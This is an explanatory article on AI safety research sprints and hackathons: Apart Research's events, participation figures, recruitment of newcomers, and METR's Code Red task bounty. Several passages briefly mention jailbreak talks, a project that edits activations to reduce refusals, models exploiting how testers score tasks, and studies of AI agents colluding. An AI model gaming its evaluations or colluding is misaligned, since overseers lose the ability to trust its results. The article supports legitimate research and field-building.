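# Hackathons and research sprints as a way into AI safety work

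## What an AI safety research sprint is

An AI safety research sprint is a short event, usually one weekend long, in which small teams research the risks of artificial intelligence and submit a written report for judging. Organisers use the words "sprint" and "hackathon" interchangeably. Most sprints run online, and in some cities participants work together in person at a site called a hub. Apart Research, a remote organisation with a handful of staff, has run more than fifty sprints since 2022. It uses them to find engineers, physicists and other technical people who might move into AI safety.

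AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it is experimental work at a computer, such as measuring what a model can do when someone asks it for dangerous help, or looking inside a neural network to find out how it reaches its answers (interpretability). Other researchers work on governance, the rules and checks that companies and states could adopt.

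Dewi Erwan of the training organisation BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Apart Research had already cited a shortage of researchers as a reason to run hackathons in its 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager to organize and execute international AI safety hackathons*. Organisers also hope that outsiders will think differently. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) argue that having many teams from a broad pool attack problems in their own ways can show which problems are tractable and where a field has blind spots.

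### The parts of a sprint

Hackathons began in the early 2000s as small competitions in which mostly junior programmers built software for pizza and sometimes the prospect of a job. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2022) traces the format's spread into science, government and education. It defines a hackathon as a time-bounded, participant-driven event organised to serve a particular goal. Teams try to make something they can share, though Falk and colleagues consider it acceptable, and sometimes desirable, for a team to make nothing. Submitting something matters more in a research sprint, because judges read the reports and organisers use them to decide whom to help next, so a team that submits nothing is mostly overlooked.

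A sprint has a fixed length, normally 48 to 72 hours. In a March 2023 sprint in Apart's series, then called Alignment Jam, teams had from 7:30 pm on Friday until 4 am on Monday, Central European time. People of all skill levels could enter, alone or in teams of up to five, and those who came alone could look for teammates after the opening talk. A team's submission is a short report with any code and data behind it. The organisers of a 2026 sprint asked for four to eight pages.

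Judges then score the submissions, and the best teams win modest prizes. For the biosecurity sprint of April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues expected more than 100 teams, more than 40 judges and $6,000 in prizes. That is less than $60 a team, which is too little to be a reason to enter. Top teams could also win an invitation to continue their work in a fellowship, which is probably the better prize for someone hoping to change career.

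In October 2026, participants in Apart Research's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026) designed experiments on when AI agents collude, for instance in a market, and on how an auditor could tell collusion from coincidence. Each research question came with starter material: existing papers, open code, a project idea that fits into a weekend, a rough cost estimate, and a version that runs on an ordinary laptop. The organisers required no background in AI and pitched the event at people in quantitative finance, who already know how to look for suspicious patterns in trading data.

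A product hackathon expects a different result from a research sprint. *Hacking away at p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, describes one where a dozen teams worked for over twelve hours. Every project had to contribute to AI safety and be a viable business that could grow to the size venture investors want. A research team can, in principle, do well with an experiment that could never be sold. The two formats can overlap, as in Apart Research's *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, run with BlueDot, which asked for working prototypes of defences against biological and cyber threats. Hackathons are also not always open to everyone. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* (2026) invited applications for four days of improving a website in person at a hotel in Blackpool.

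Courses and fellowships are the other common ways in. People in a course, such as those BlueDot runs, learn about the field largely through discussion, whereas people in a sprint try to add something small to it, often while still learning the basics. A full-time fellowship requires much more of people and selects them beforehand, but selection at a sprint comes after the work. MATS (2025), a mentored research programme, took its scholars for a summer, during which they wrote research plans and presented their projects at a symposium. Applications for the next round were due by early October.

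### From Stockholm to Apart Sprints

The idea predates Apart's series. In May 2018, AI week (2018) advertised a 48-hour "AI for good" hackathon in Stockholm, with a track on trust in AI. One of its three hosts was a master's student in physics. Osika (2018), in *AI Safety Hackathon*, put online the materials for a hackathon at the same event on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. They included the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the AI Safety Gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which a researcher can watch a learning agent go wrong. Newcomers therefore had material to read and run, much as at the later sprints.

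Esben Kran and Apart Research began their hackathons on 30 September 2022 with the *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022). Participants studied language models through their answers, roughly as a cognitive psychologist studies people. The organisers also wanted to know whether hackathons produce real research results, give participants research experience, and could be a scalable way to join the field. In *Results from the language model hackathon*, Kran (2022) reported 29 sign-ups, 15 participants and 7 projects after 44 hours, with $2,000 in prizes.

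A second event, on interpretability, ran from 11 to 13 November, and Alignment Jam (2022) advertised it as "48 hours intense research". Apart's later totals usually start from that month, so they may leave out the September event. The early sprints ran on itch.io, a site that calls such events jams, and the series was called Alignment Jams. In a funding application from about January 2024, Apart Research used both the old and new names, "Research Sprints (Alignment Jams)". By July 2024, Kran's description on the *Apart Research* page of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, mentioned only the Apart Sprints.

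Other organizations began partnering on Apart Research's sprints early, and some had work they needed done. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, held a sprint with Apart in March 2024. According to Apart, the partnership gave METR hundreds of evaluation tasks (defined pieces of work that testers set an AI system) and a look at people it might hire. BlueDot became a regular partner in 2025 and 2026, and in October 2026 its staff wrote about a weekend hackathon of their own on AI tools for better decisions. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, has also worked with Apart. For a sprint on technical governance in January 2026, Apart worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance group and the company Lucid Computing, which offered the best participants a faster route to a job interview.

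Local groups supply the rooms and many of the people. Renan Araujo, who ran a hub for Brazilian students in April 2023, wrote in a comment on Apart Research's funding application that his group had considered holding its own hackathon, but finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work. Apart supplied all of these. By 2026 the arrangement had spread well beyond the usual centres of AI safety. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026) reports 17 hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region at a single event. AI Safety México ran two of them, in Mérida and Guadalajara.

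### How many sprints, how many people

In 2023, Apart held 17 sprints with more than 1,000 participants. Its running totals have risen steeply since then. Kamil Alaa, who runs operations at Apart, gives the newest total in *AIxBio Hackathon* (2026). All figures below are Apart's own.

| Date of count | Sprints | Participants | Submissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | over 900 | 168 | Apart Research |
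| About January 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | Apart Research |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | over 3,500 | not given | Apart Research |
| November 2025 | 45 | over 5,000 | 485 | Apart Research |
| January 2026 | 55 | over 6,000 | not given | Apart Research |
| April 2026 | over 55 | over 7,000 | not given | Kamil Alaa |

The trend is real, but the individual figures are less reliable. Apart's total rose by ten between November 2025 and January 2026, though it had previously averaged fewer than two sprints a month, so it probably changed what it counts as a sprint. The November figures are also slightly inconsistent, because Apart reported five hackathons since June, which should have raised the total from 42 to 47.

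"Participant" is the looser of the two terms. With 485 submissions and teams of at most five or six, no more than about 2,900 of the 5,000 participants in the November count can have been on a team that submitted a project. The rest attended without submitting, or only signed up. The same total appeared while a sprint with "over 1000+ participants" was still running, and a round number given that early is more likely to be a count of registrations than of people working on projects. At the first event, about half of those who signed up took part.

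Submissions, which are harder to inflate, have also grown. The Global South sprint of June 2026 received 216, slightly more than the 209 that Apart counted across its 19 sprints from November 2022 to about January 2024.

### Why a weekend might find researchers

Apart Research argues that sprints let people test their fit for AI safety research without disrupting their careers, and it deliberately aims them at people who already have experience in science or engineering. Suppose a robotics engineer with a job and a family wonders whether she would be any good at this research. A traditional fellowship may require her to move to another city or take months off work, and she has to decide before she knows whether she likes the research or can do it. A sprint takes a weekend, and if it goes badly, she is back at her job on Monday.

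The second argument for sprints is that they show a selection committee what applicants can do. A committee that reads CVs looks for signs of past work in the field, and our engineer has none, so she may look weaker than a student who has taken the right courses. If both spend the same two days on the same problem, the committee can compare their work. Esben Kran, answering the question *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* (2025), said the hackathons engaged people in research "without CV discrimination". He estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of participants were mid-career technical people, though he said he would need to double-check the number.

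Together, the two halves let an organiser admit people freely and select strictly afterwards. Organisers don't have to predict who has talent, because participants show it in their work, and the expensive help (mentors, computing power, months of supervision) can go to the few whose work earned it. Apart calls this a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit. It considers the many people who leave after one weekend part of the design, since they still gain some experience and a piece of work they can show.

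The reports may be a less clear signal of ability than they seem. Falk and colleagues note that people at hackathons often pick tasks that interest them over tasks that match their skills, because they have come to learn. An expert who does this may hand in mediocre work, and the judges will then underrate her for the curiosity the organisers want. A team report also doesn't show who did what, and a two-day sprint rewards speed more than the patience that long research needs.

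Araujo raised a different worry in 2023. He was unsure about the quality of the research and suggested that aiming for publication might be a mistake, but he gave money anyway because he thought the value lay in finding people. A sprint can help find promising researchers even if their papers are clumsy, provided that someone reads the papers closely and follows up. The research has to be good if the sprint's purpose is to produce findings.

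For the theory to work, someone who signs up usually has to get through six steps. She has to attend and then submit a project. Her team has to continue after the weekend, without the deadline and the company, usually in one of Apart's follow-on programmes, and turn a rough report into publishable research. Then an employer has to hire her, and she has to stay in the field. Some people go almost straight from a good weekend project to a job. For everyone else, the losses multiply. If half the people made it through each step, fewer than two in a hundred would complete all six, and some of those would have got there without the sprint.

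## Recruiting people from outside the field

Before the robotics engineer can attend a sprint, she has to hear about it and decide that it is for people like her. Organisers have two main ways of reaching her. They can advertise a standalone sprint on AI safety, or they can add a safety track to a general hackathon, where hundreds of programmers turn up anyway. (A track is a theme that teams can enter, usually with its own prize.)

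Everyone at a standalone sprint has chosen the subject, and the organisers control the schedule, tasks and rules. But advertising an AI safety event may mostly attract people who already care about AI safety. A safety track at a general hackathon introduces the subject to people outside the field, and the host event arranges the venue. However, most of those people came to build something else, and the safety organisers have a few hours to persuade them to work on safety instead.

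### The safety track at AI ATL

Yixiong, co-director of Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, wrote an account of running a track at AI ATL, the university's biggest AI hackathon. The teams' task was to build evaluations of models' safety-relevant capabilities or behavior.

The group worked hard to make the track attractive. It listed Apart and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as supporters, and Anthropic promoted it alongside its own track. The background reading took about half an hour. Apart ran a workshop on building and testing AI agents, METR gave a talk on the case for evaluations, and the Center for AI Safety gave one on jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. About 30 people came to each. Mentors held office hours in person and online.

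AI ATL had about 350 hackers, who submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track, and Yixiong considered six of their projects solid. Most of the others were not serious safety entries, because teams could submit a project to as many tracks as they liked. Yixiong estimated that about 100 hackers had light contact with AI safety, such as reading the track page or attending a workshop, and that 20 engaged more deeply. Teams averaged about three people, so those 20 are probably more or less the members of the six solid teams.

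Most of the six projects came from people new to the field, and they were respectable for a weekend's work. The one Yixiong ranked highest put a model in a realistic setting with sensitive data and measured how well it withstood several kinds of attack. Another team altered a model's internal activations to make it refuse fewer requests, then measured how often it still refused. A third tried to compare how well models and humans notice when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer.

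So roughly 6 per cent of the people in the building engaged seriously. Yixiong names several reasons why the number was not higher:

- Hackers wanted to use the tools they already knew and thought they had no advantage in an unfamiliar subject. Yixiong considers this probably the main shortcoming, and advises telling people that popular libraries and frameworks are useful for safety work too.
- Safety competed with the other tracks. Many of these rewarded the "best use" of some product, and a serious safety project didn't fit them, so a team that chose safety gave up its chance at the other prizes.
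- Publicity came too late or in the wrong place. Hackers usually settle on an idea by the end of the first day, and they don't read announcements on Slack or Discord. The group had no table at check-in, the one moment when everyone was there.
- People were confused about what the track wanted from them. Yixiong recommends example projects, starter code and far fewer words.

The rule on multiple entries let teams enter irrelevant projects in the track without giving anything up, and it penalised teams that took the subject seriously. It is also the hardest problem to fix, because the host sets the rules. The group might have got round it by asking for something any team could add to its project, such as a safety test of its product.

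Yixiong guesses that a strong physical presence would have doubled the number of solid submissions. This could be right, but it is one organiser's impression of one event, and nobody has tested the causes separately. Working with the host was also painful. The main organisers never really understood the track and seemed to find it a chore, though Yixiong warns that this may have been an unusual case. Yixiong doesn't report what the 20 engaged hackers did afterwards, so the account can't show whether the track recruited anyone.

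### Where standalone sprints find people

Yixiong thinks a general hackathon draws a different crowd from a standalone safety event, so it is better for reaching new audiences. That is plausible, but some standalone events have also reached people new to the field. *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* describes one run by a new student group at UC Chile, with 40 people in person, 10 online and 13 submissions. Of the 26 who answered a survey afterwards, 76 per cent had not heard of AI safety before the event. If they were typical, the event introduced nearly 40 people to the subject. Georgia Tech's track reached more people, but most of them only read a page or attended a talk, while participants in Chile spent at least two days on a problem.

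The Chilean organisers recruited people from outside the field by working with other student organisations, which had a much wider reach than a new safety group. They also called the event a "Thinkathon" so that people who don't program would feel welcome. About 11 per cent of the participants studied business or economics, and a few studied medicine, biochemistry or neuroscience.

For the Global South sprint in June 2026, AI Safety México drew most of its participants from two partner universities and held introductory talks in the months before the event. None of its participants arrived with research experience in AI safety. The organiser of the sprint's Bogotá hub spent $177 on LinkedIn advertisements and received 179 applications, according to *Running the Bogota Hub*, though it is unclear how many came from the advertisements. Of 13 attendees who answered a survey before the event,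 two had published work in AI safety and nine had at most taken a course or read about it.

Who passes on the invitation therefore seems to matter more than whether the event is standalone. A post on an AI safety forum reaches the forum's readers, and an email from an engineering society reaches engineers. Organisers have tried other channels too. Apart advertises on Meetup, a site for local events. On the event page for the Cape Town hub, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, AI Safety South Africa promised a 500-rand gift to anyone whose referred friend finished among the top three participants in Africa. This is clever because it rewards people for thinking about who would be good at research and costs almost nothing if they guess wrong.

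Newcomers also bring expectations from other fields. Many of the Mexican participants arrived with what the organisers call an "industry MVP mindset". They expected to build a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers can use, rather than answer a question. The organisers noticed this during a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, so mentors had time to redirect the teams. Showing a past report in the advertisement might have prevented some of the confusion, since most programmers take "hackathon" to mean building a product.

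### Students or mid-career engineers?

Universities are convenient partners, but they mostly supply students. Roughly 54 per cent of the Chilean participants were about to start their first year of university, and the Mexican participants were mostly students or people early in their careers. Apart, by contrast, says it wants experienced scientists and engineers.

In the 2025 thread *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, Esben Kran listed the criticism that Apart is "an undergraduate talent pipeline" among common misunderstandings of its work. He wrote that most sprint participants were graduate students or further along, and gave an unchecked estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of participants were mid-career. Apart's summary of its results that November gave totals for participants, submissions and fellows, but no breakdown by career stage.

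Kran's figure is still the best available for Apart's sprints as a whole, but it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, most participants were not mid-career. It is also unclear whether he counted everyone who signed up, which could include busy engineers who registered but never found a free weekend to take part. The local figures don't show that his is wrong, because they come from a few in-person events, mostly near universities, and the people who join Apart's sprints from home may well be older. Apart could settle the matter by asking about career stage at registration and publishing the answers separately for registrants and submitters.

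AI safety may be particularly short of experienced people. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes a field with many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so employers prefer candidates who can work alone from the start. If that is right, recruiting a few people who have already led engineering teams might let organisations take on more juniors, whereas a hundred more undergraduates would mostly add to the number waiting for jobs. Funders may see it this way too. One commenter in the 2025 thread speculated that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, wanted to move money away from early-career programmes. Kran replied that the foundation had not withdrawn any funding from Apart, though it had given less than he hoped.

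In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Apart Research named the difficulty of serving both mid-career and early-career people as a risk. It considers remote, part-time work essential for people changing careers. This is a good reason to think that experienced engineers can take part, but not that they will hear about the event or want to come.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that organisers should invite experienced people directly instead of waiting for them to apply. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them, with no application process, to two days of talks on AI safety. The same approach could work for physicists or mathematicians, whose records are also easy to look up. A commenter replied that obstacles are useful because they select for commitment, but conceded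 that family duties can stop even committed people.

A sprint organiser could combine the two ideas by inviting people based on their record and using the weekend to test their interest. Someone who gives up two days and hands in a report has shown some commitment, even if they weren't expecting the invitation. This seems more promising than another round of general advertising, though it takes more work per person and nobody appears to have tried it at a sprint on any scale.

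Experienced people who attend a weekend event would still have trouble getting hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Five of the seven described screening questions that tested whether a candidate knew the community's events, programmes and vocabulary. One candidate with a decade of product experience was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what would count. A sprint report could help, since it is work in a form that AI safety researchers recognise. Most interviewees had responded to an earlier article on the subject, and many worked in policy, law or operations, so engineers may have an easier time.

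### Events aimed at women

Organisers rarely publish figures on gender. In Chile, 20 per cent of participants were women or non-binary people, and the organisers admitted that they had no great ideas for improving this. That share is about what one would expect of a student hackathon. *The Journey of CodeLab* (2025), a history of a Brazilian student group, reports that women made up 22 per cent of participants at the group's events before it launched a women's hackathon, SheHacks. An earlier women-only event, in 2018, drew 101 registrations for 32 places, so a lack of interest does not fully explain the low share at other events. The group selected 56 of the applicants, and 21 took part.

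Research on hackathons in other fields gives some reasons why women stay away. *Bridging the Quantum Divide* (2026) summarises a study in which women often expected a hostile, highly competitive event full of men. Dropping the prizes and putting beginners first improved attendance. The name also seems to matter, since people find "code jam" friendlier than "hackathon". By this account, Apart's old name, Alignment Jams, was probably better for this purpose. *Affirmative Hackathon for Software Developers with Disabilities* (2025) describes another study, which found that women came to learn skills, meet people and get practical experience, and felt more comfortable with female mentors.

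Apart, BlueDot and the group Women Who Do Data held a Women in AI Safety Hackathon in March 2025, on the weekend of International Women's Day. In its Meetup listing, *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, Women in Tech Dubai told participants they needed no experience with AI. The student group 42AI ran a site in Paris, and its *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* reports more than 350 participants worldwide and five submissions from Paris. Most of the Paris participants were attempting a research paper for the first time.

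The event clearly reached newcomers, but it is hard to tell how well it reached women. 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research* states that men could enter too, and the published results give no breakdown by gender. The organisers followed some of the research by welcoming beginners and recruiting through women's networks, but they kept the cash prizes and the word "hackathon".

### Which barriers a weekend can lower

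Open-source software is a useful comparison because its projects also depend on unpaid newcomers who don't know where to begin. In *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role*, Mahmoud, Nolte and Pfahl (2023) listed the barriers these newcomers face and searched for evidence that hackathons lower them. They found eight relevant papers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence that hackathons help people find a suitable first task, find a mentor, set up the software and make up for missing technical knowledge. They also found evidence that hackathons help with most communication problems. They found no studies on fear of judgement, low confidence in one's own ability, performance anxiety, shyness or weak English, so hackathons may still help with these. All the positive results come from hackathons outside open source, so they are only indirect evidence about open source and even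 less direct evidence about AI safety.

Still, the pattern fits how sprints work. Starter material gives a newcomer a place to begin, and she can find teammates among people who have the same deadline and also need a team. If she lacks knowledge of the field, she can ask a mentor or team up with someone who has it. Organisers can solve all these problems for her once she has arrived.

Fear of lacking the skill is different because an engineer who expects to embarrass herself may never register, and then no mentor can reassure her. "No experience required" removes a formal condition, but she may not believe it. Talks before the event, like those in Mexico, probably help more, since she can see who else is coming and ask a naive question without having to produce anything. Language can also keep people from registering, so the Chilean organisers wrote their problem descriptions in Spanish.

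Mentoring newcomers may not make them stay. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers* (2023) examined "good first issues", small tasks that open-source projects set aside for beginners. When an expert got involved, newcomers' success with their first contribution was 71 per cent higher, but they were less likely to stay. One explanation is that people who receive a lot of help don't learn to manage without it. Another is that experts step in to help struggling newcomers, who tend to leave anyway. The paper defends mentoring on the grounds that 64 per cent of the newcomers who contributed again had received expert help. This is not very persuasive, because experts were involved in about 70 per cent of all the tasks.

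Sprint organisers should probably offer newcomers mentoring, since someone who fails on her first try has little reason to return. But they should be careful about assuming that a team that wrote its report with a lot of mentoring can carry on alone.

### Prizes, credits and introductions

Like the biosecurity sprint, other events offered little cash. The women's event offered $1,800, or about $5 per participant. Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon* in January 2026 offered $2,000 for more than 500 participants, or at most $4 each. Even the November 2025 sprint, for which Apart Research reported over $20,000 in prizes and more than 1,000 participants, offered only about $20 per person.

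Computing credits are worth more to most participants, because every team gets them. Apart's partners give each team $400 of computing time, which lets someone with an ordinary laptop run experiments on rented hardware. However, the credits will only attract people who already know how they would use them.

Organisers also offer introductions to people in the field. The best teams in the manipulation sprint could present their work at a workshop in Paris. For the governance sprint later that month, Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* offered interviews for two fellowships as well as the job interviews at Lucid Computing. Well-known names also make an unfamiliar subject look respectable. Yixiong thinks official sponsorship by a notable company, with a notable judge, would probably be the biggest attraction at a general hackathon, but it would be very difficult to get.

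Feedback from researchers costs less than prizes and also reaches teams that have no chance of winning. In Chile, mentors joined remotely from abroad, and participants rated their help 4.4 out of 5. The Cape Town hub advertised expert feedback alongside its $1,000 prize.

No organiser seems to have tested which of these inducements attracts which people. An organiser could easily do so by sending two versions of the same invitation to similar mailing lists, one leading with the prize and the other with feedback from a named researcher, and comparing who submits a report. Until someone does this, organisers who want more women or more mid-career engineers have some reason to spend less on prizes. The money means little to people with good jobs, and the research on women's attendance suggests that competing for it puts some people off.

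## Setting problems that engineers and physicists can work on

An engineer who joins a sprint on Friday evening can only be useful if the problem requires something she already knows. The organisers could ask our robotics engineer, for example, to find out whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) can repair a robot's faulty control program. She knows more about repairing such programs than most AI safety researchers do, and she can start the same evening. If they instead ask her how to make AI systems honest, she will probably spend the weekend finding out what other people have tried and repeating some of it badly, and her years of debugging machines won't help much.

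Organisers can rewrite many safety problems this way. Apart Research opened its Meetup advertisement for the January 2026 governance sprint with the technical facts that the hardware used to train the largest models can be tracked and that training runs leave signatures in their use of computing power. The underlying problem is partly political, since states would need a way to check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, but someone who runs data centres will see work in it that she can do.

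A problem can also be too familiar. BlueDot Impact published a software engineer's account of a one-week sprint in which most participants were software engineers. They could improve the tools that researchers use or try to reproduce a published result. The engineer leaned towards tools, which felt more familiar, but a mentor pushed for reproduction. So the engineer spent the week trying to reproduce METR's finding that some models "solve" research tasks by exploiting the way testers score them. Someone who fixes software bugs all week is useful immediately, but she learns little about whether she would enjoy research. The best problem for her is probably one that lets her apply skills she already has to a question that is new to her.

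Apart and its partners have tried very different ways of tailoring problems to participants. METR told participants exactly what to build and paid them for it. Physicists and AI safety researchers described open questions in the language of physics, and other organisers asked participants to create companies.

### Code Red: building tests for METR

METR tests whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves onto new servers. It wanted a large and varied set of tasks for these tests, so it offered to pay outsiders to write them. Apart built the Code Red hackathon around this offer and held it from 22 to 24 March 2024.

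A task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can set up afresh each time. The agent receives a prompt, types commands or runs code, and ends the task by submitting its work. METR's *Bounty*, the original call for tasks, lists what a task author has to supply. The main item is a program file that sets up the machine and specifies what the agent may use, such as internet access. The file can also define easier or harder variants and score the result automatically. The task author adds any data the agent needs, a guide to solving the task, and examples of good and bad results.

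Our engineer might take a controller she once had to repair, break it again in the same way, and ask the agent to make a simulated arm follow ten paths. The score would be the share of paths the arm completes. METR wanted everyday work of this sort, made difficult by ordinary annoyances such as messy data or a broken Python installation. It preferred such tasks to clever puzzles and to elaborate stories in which the agent has to blackmail someone. Apart Research gave examples more directly related to the danger, such as setting up a new server so that nobody could track its network traffic, or listing the staff at 20 companies who can approve purchases above $10,000.

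METR also had several stricter requirements:

- The task should take a professional at least six hours, and some tasks should take more than 20.
- The solution should not be online, because a model may have memorised it in training.
- The score should run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partial success.
- Agents should get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task depended on browsing the web, a small improvement in browsing would raise all the scores at once and look like a leap in general ability.

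One of METR's examples shows how much ordinary engineering judgement this takes. The agent must build a web page for playing an obscure variant of a well-known board game. The setup is simple, and players have already found the ambiguities in the rules. But scoring is slow, because someone has to check that the program handles every odd position correctly. METR therefore requires that the program can load any position in a standard format, so the scorer can go straight to the difficult cases. An experienced software tester might well think of this without having read a paper on AI safety.

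### Why every task needs a tester

Before METR would accept a task, someone other than its author had to do it, knowing only what the prompt said. This tester kept a log, normally updating it every half hour, and noted anything confusing. The test was meant to find faults the author could no longer see, such as a missing file, an ambiguous instruction, a shortcut, or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer because of its format. METR considered this checking the main difficulty in assessing tasks and expected it to take a substantial part of the total work. The author and tester could split the money however they liked.

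At Code Red, participants could test each other's tasks. Safe AI Lausanne, which ran a hub at the Swiss university EPFL, told its participants to look for testers with different professional backgrounds. The advice is sensible, but there was very little time for testing. *METR x Apart LLM Testing Hackathon Hub @EPFL* gives the length of the event as 54 hours. A tester needs roughly ten hours for a ten-hour task and can't begin until the author has built it, so nobody could realistically build and test a 20-hour task before Sunday night.

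Some participants also lacked the skills they needed. In one small local group, two friends stayed up on the last night to test another team's task, and a third joined them at three in the morning. By half past four they realised they couldn't do it well and apologised to the other team. Two members of the same group had also tried to build tasks but had gone back to writing descriptions.

Even professionals often fail at METR's tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on 558 timed human attempts at METR's longer tasks. Only 286 succeeded, although the people making them averaged about five years of relevant experience. So when a weekend tester fails, the person who wrote the task can't tell whether it is faulty or merely hard, and may need a second tester to find out.

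### The payment rule

METR paid three times what it would cost to hire a professional to do the task, plus a possible bonus. If a task would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, the normal payment was $3,000. METR could add a bonus of, for example, 50 per cent if the task was easy to set up and covered an important ability that its other tasks missed, which would bring the total to the $4,500 in Apart's advertisement. METR later simplified the rule to $300 for each hour a professional would need.

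The $3,000 for a task is much more than the few dollars per participant that most sprints offer, but it is roughly what a good engineer would charge for the work. Apart estimated two to six hours for writing a specification and six to twelve for building the task. With ten hours of testing, the author and tester together would work 18 to 28 hours, which comes to about $110 to $170 an hour. METR also paid only if it accepted the task.

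Paying by task length gave authors a reason to write the long, hard tasks that METR wanted most. But long tasks are also the hardest to test in a weekend.

METR reduced the risk for task authors by approving specifications first and telling them what a finished task would earn. In its later guide for authors, *Specification*, METR promised comments within a few days, which is fast enough for someone working alone over a month but too slow to help at a weekend hackathon. Code Red addressed this by offering office hours with METR's staff. In the open programme, METR told one confused contributor that it probably had no time to walk people through the setup.

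### From 230 ideas to 28 tasks

In a late 2024 funding application, Apart Research reported 168 participants and the number of ideas, specifications and working tasks they produced.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Payment for good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 230 | | $20 |
| Specifications | 108 | 47% | $200 |
| Working tasks | 28 | 26% | $3,000 to $4,500 for a ten-hour task |

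About half the ideas became specifications and a quarter of the specifications became working tasks, so 12 per cent of ideas reached the end. There was one working task for every six participants. These proportions are approximate, because participants could also start from an idea in METR's own database. It is unclear how many of the 28 tasks METR accepted and paid for.

The first loss hardly matters, because an idea takes minutes and dropping the weaker half is good practice. The second loss was larger, because the 80 specifications that went no further took 160 to 480 hours to write, by Apart's estimate of two to six hours each. METR may have got some use out of them, but most of the people who wrote them probably never learned whether their task would have worked.

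An organiser who wanted more finished tasks could line up testers beforehand and leave two weeks after the event for testing. Building the tasks would also be much easier today, since coding agents can write most of the setup. They can't replace the human testers, because METR wants to know how long people take and what mistakes they make. METR also told task authors to avoid AI assistants whose makers might train on the task.

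However, the loss may have helped with finding people. Ten participants went on to Apart's fellowship, all of whom had contributed working tasks. Six were leaving jobs in tech and cybersecurity, and four were students. Apart Research reported that one participant with a background in physics and robotics later joined METR. Finishing a task takes technical skill, persistence and some care about what might confuse other people, and an employer would otherwise struggle to see all of these in a weekend.

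A career changer who did excellent work at Code Red couldn't put it online for other employers to see, because METR asked authors to keep tasks and solutions off the public web. A task is useless once models have trained on it. METR instead offered acknowledgement in its paper, possible co-authorship and a faster route through its hiring process, which is a good deal mainly for people who want to work there.

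### Did METR use the tasks?

Apart Research credits the partnership with "hundreds" of tasks, which can only be right if ideas and specifications count as tasks, or if every variant is counted separately. The second explanation is unlikely, because the part of METR's suite that Kwa and colleagues used had 97 tasks from 46 families of similar tasks, or about two per family. At that rate, 28 families would give about 60 tasks. The figure of 28 families is more informative than "hundreds" for anyone thinking of running a similar event.

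METR's later suite, HCAST, covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used it to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best models in early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Outsiders wrote some of the tasks. One contributor, abstractapplic (2025), reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* having written a task that METR used. HCAST plausibly includes some of the Code Red tasks too, given the timing, but nobody seems to have published a list that would confirm it.

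If they are, the hackathon spared METR some of the work of making tasks. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic, wrote that METR had made as few tasks as it could because making good ones from scratch is very expensive. Even so, METR stopped accepting new submissions to the bounty programme in November 2024, eight months after Code Red. By then it had paid out more than $100,000, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for authors. At base rates, that would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks.

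A crowd is good at supplying variety, because a biologist, a network administrator and a game programmer get stuck on different things. It is probably worse at avoiding faults, and METR can now tolerate very few. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a model's 99 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred faulty. If two in every hundred were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98 per cent, and its estimated time horizon would be zero.

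Task length is the other difficulty. METR was already discussing horizons of months or years in the same notes, and no team can build a month-long task and have a person test it in a weekend. So Code Red suited 2024 better than it would suit today. A similar event could still work for problems where many small, independent contributions add up. Apart has suggested demonstrating risks and developing techniques for controlling untrusted models. It has also used hackathons to test interpretability tools from the company Goodfire and to gather material for a report on the risks of many AI agents interacting.

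### The physics challenge

Apart ran the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge from 25 to 27 July 2025 with PIBBSS and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. The organisers thought AI safety, especially interpretability, had plenty of experiments but too little theory to explain them. Physicists are used to building theories of messy systems and testing them against data. A notice for the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* (2025) offered computing credits, access to OpenAI's models and hubs in Singapore, Cape Town and Toronto. The prizes totalled $2,000.

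Nobody told the physicists what to build. The organisers started from problems in AI safety and left the choice of method open, so that no branch of physics would be ruled out in advance. They described five areas:

- Interpretability: what counts as a mechanism inside a network, and how to tell real structure from something the measuring method created.
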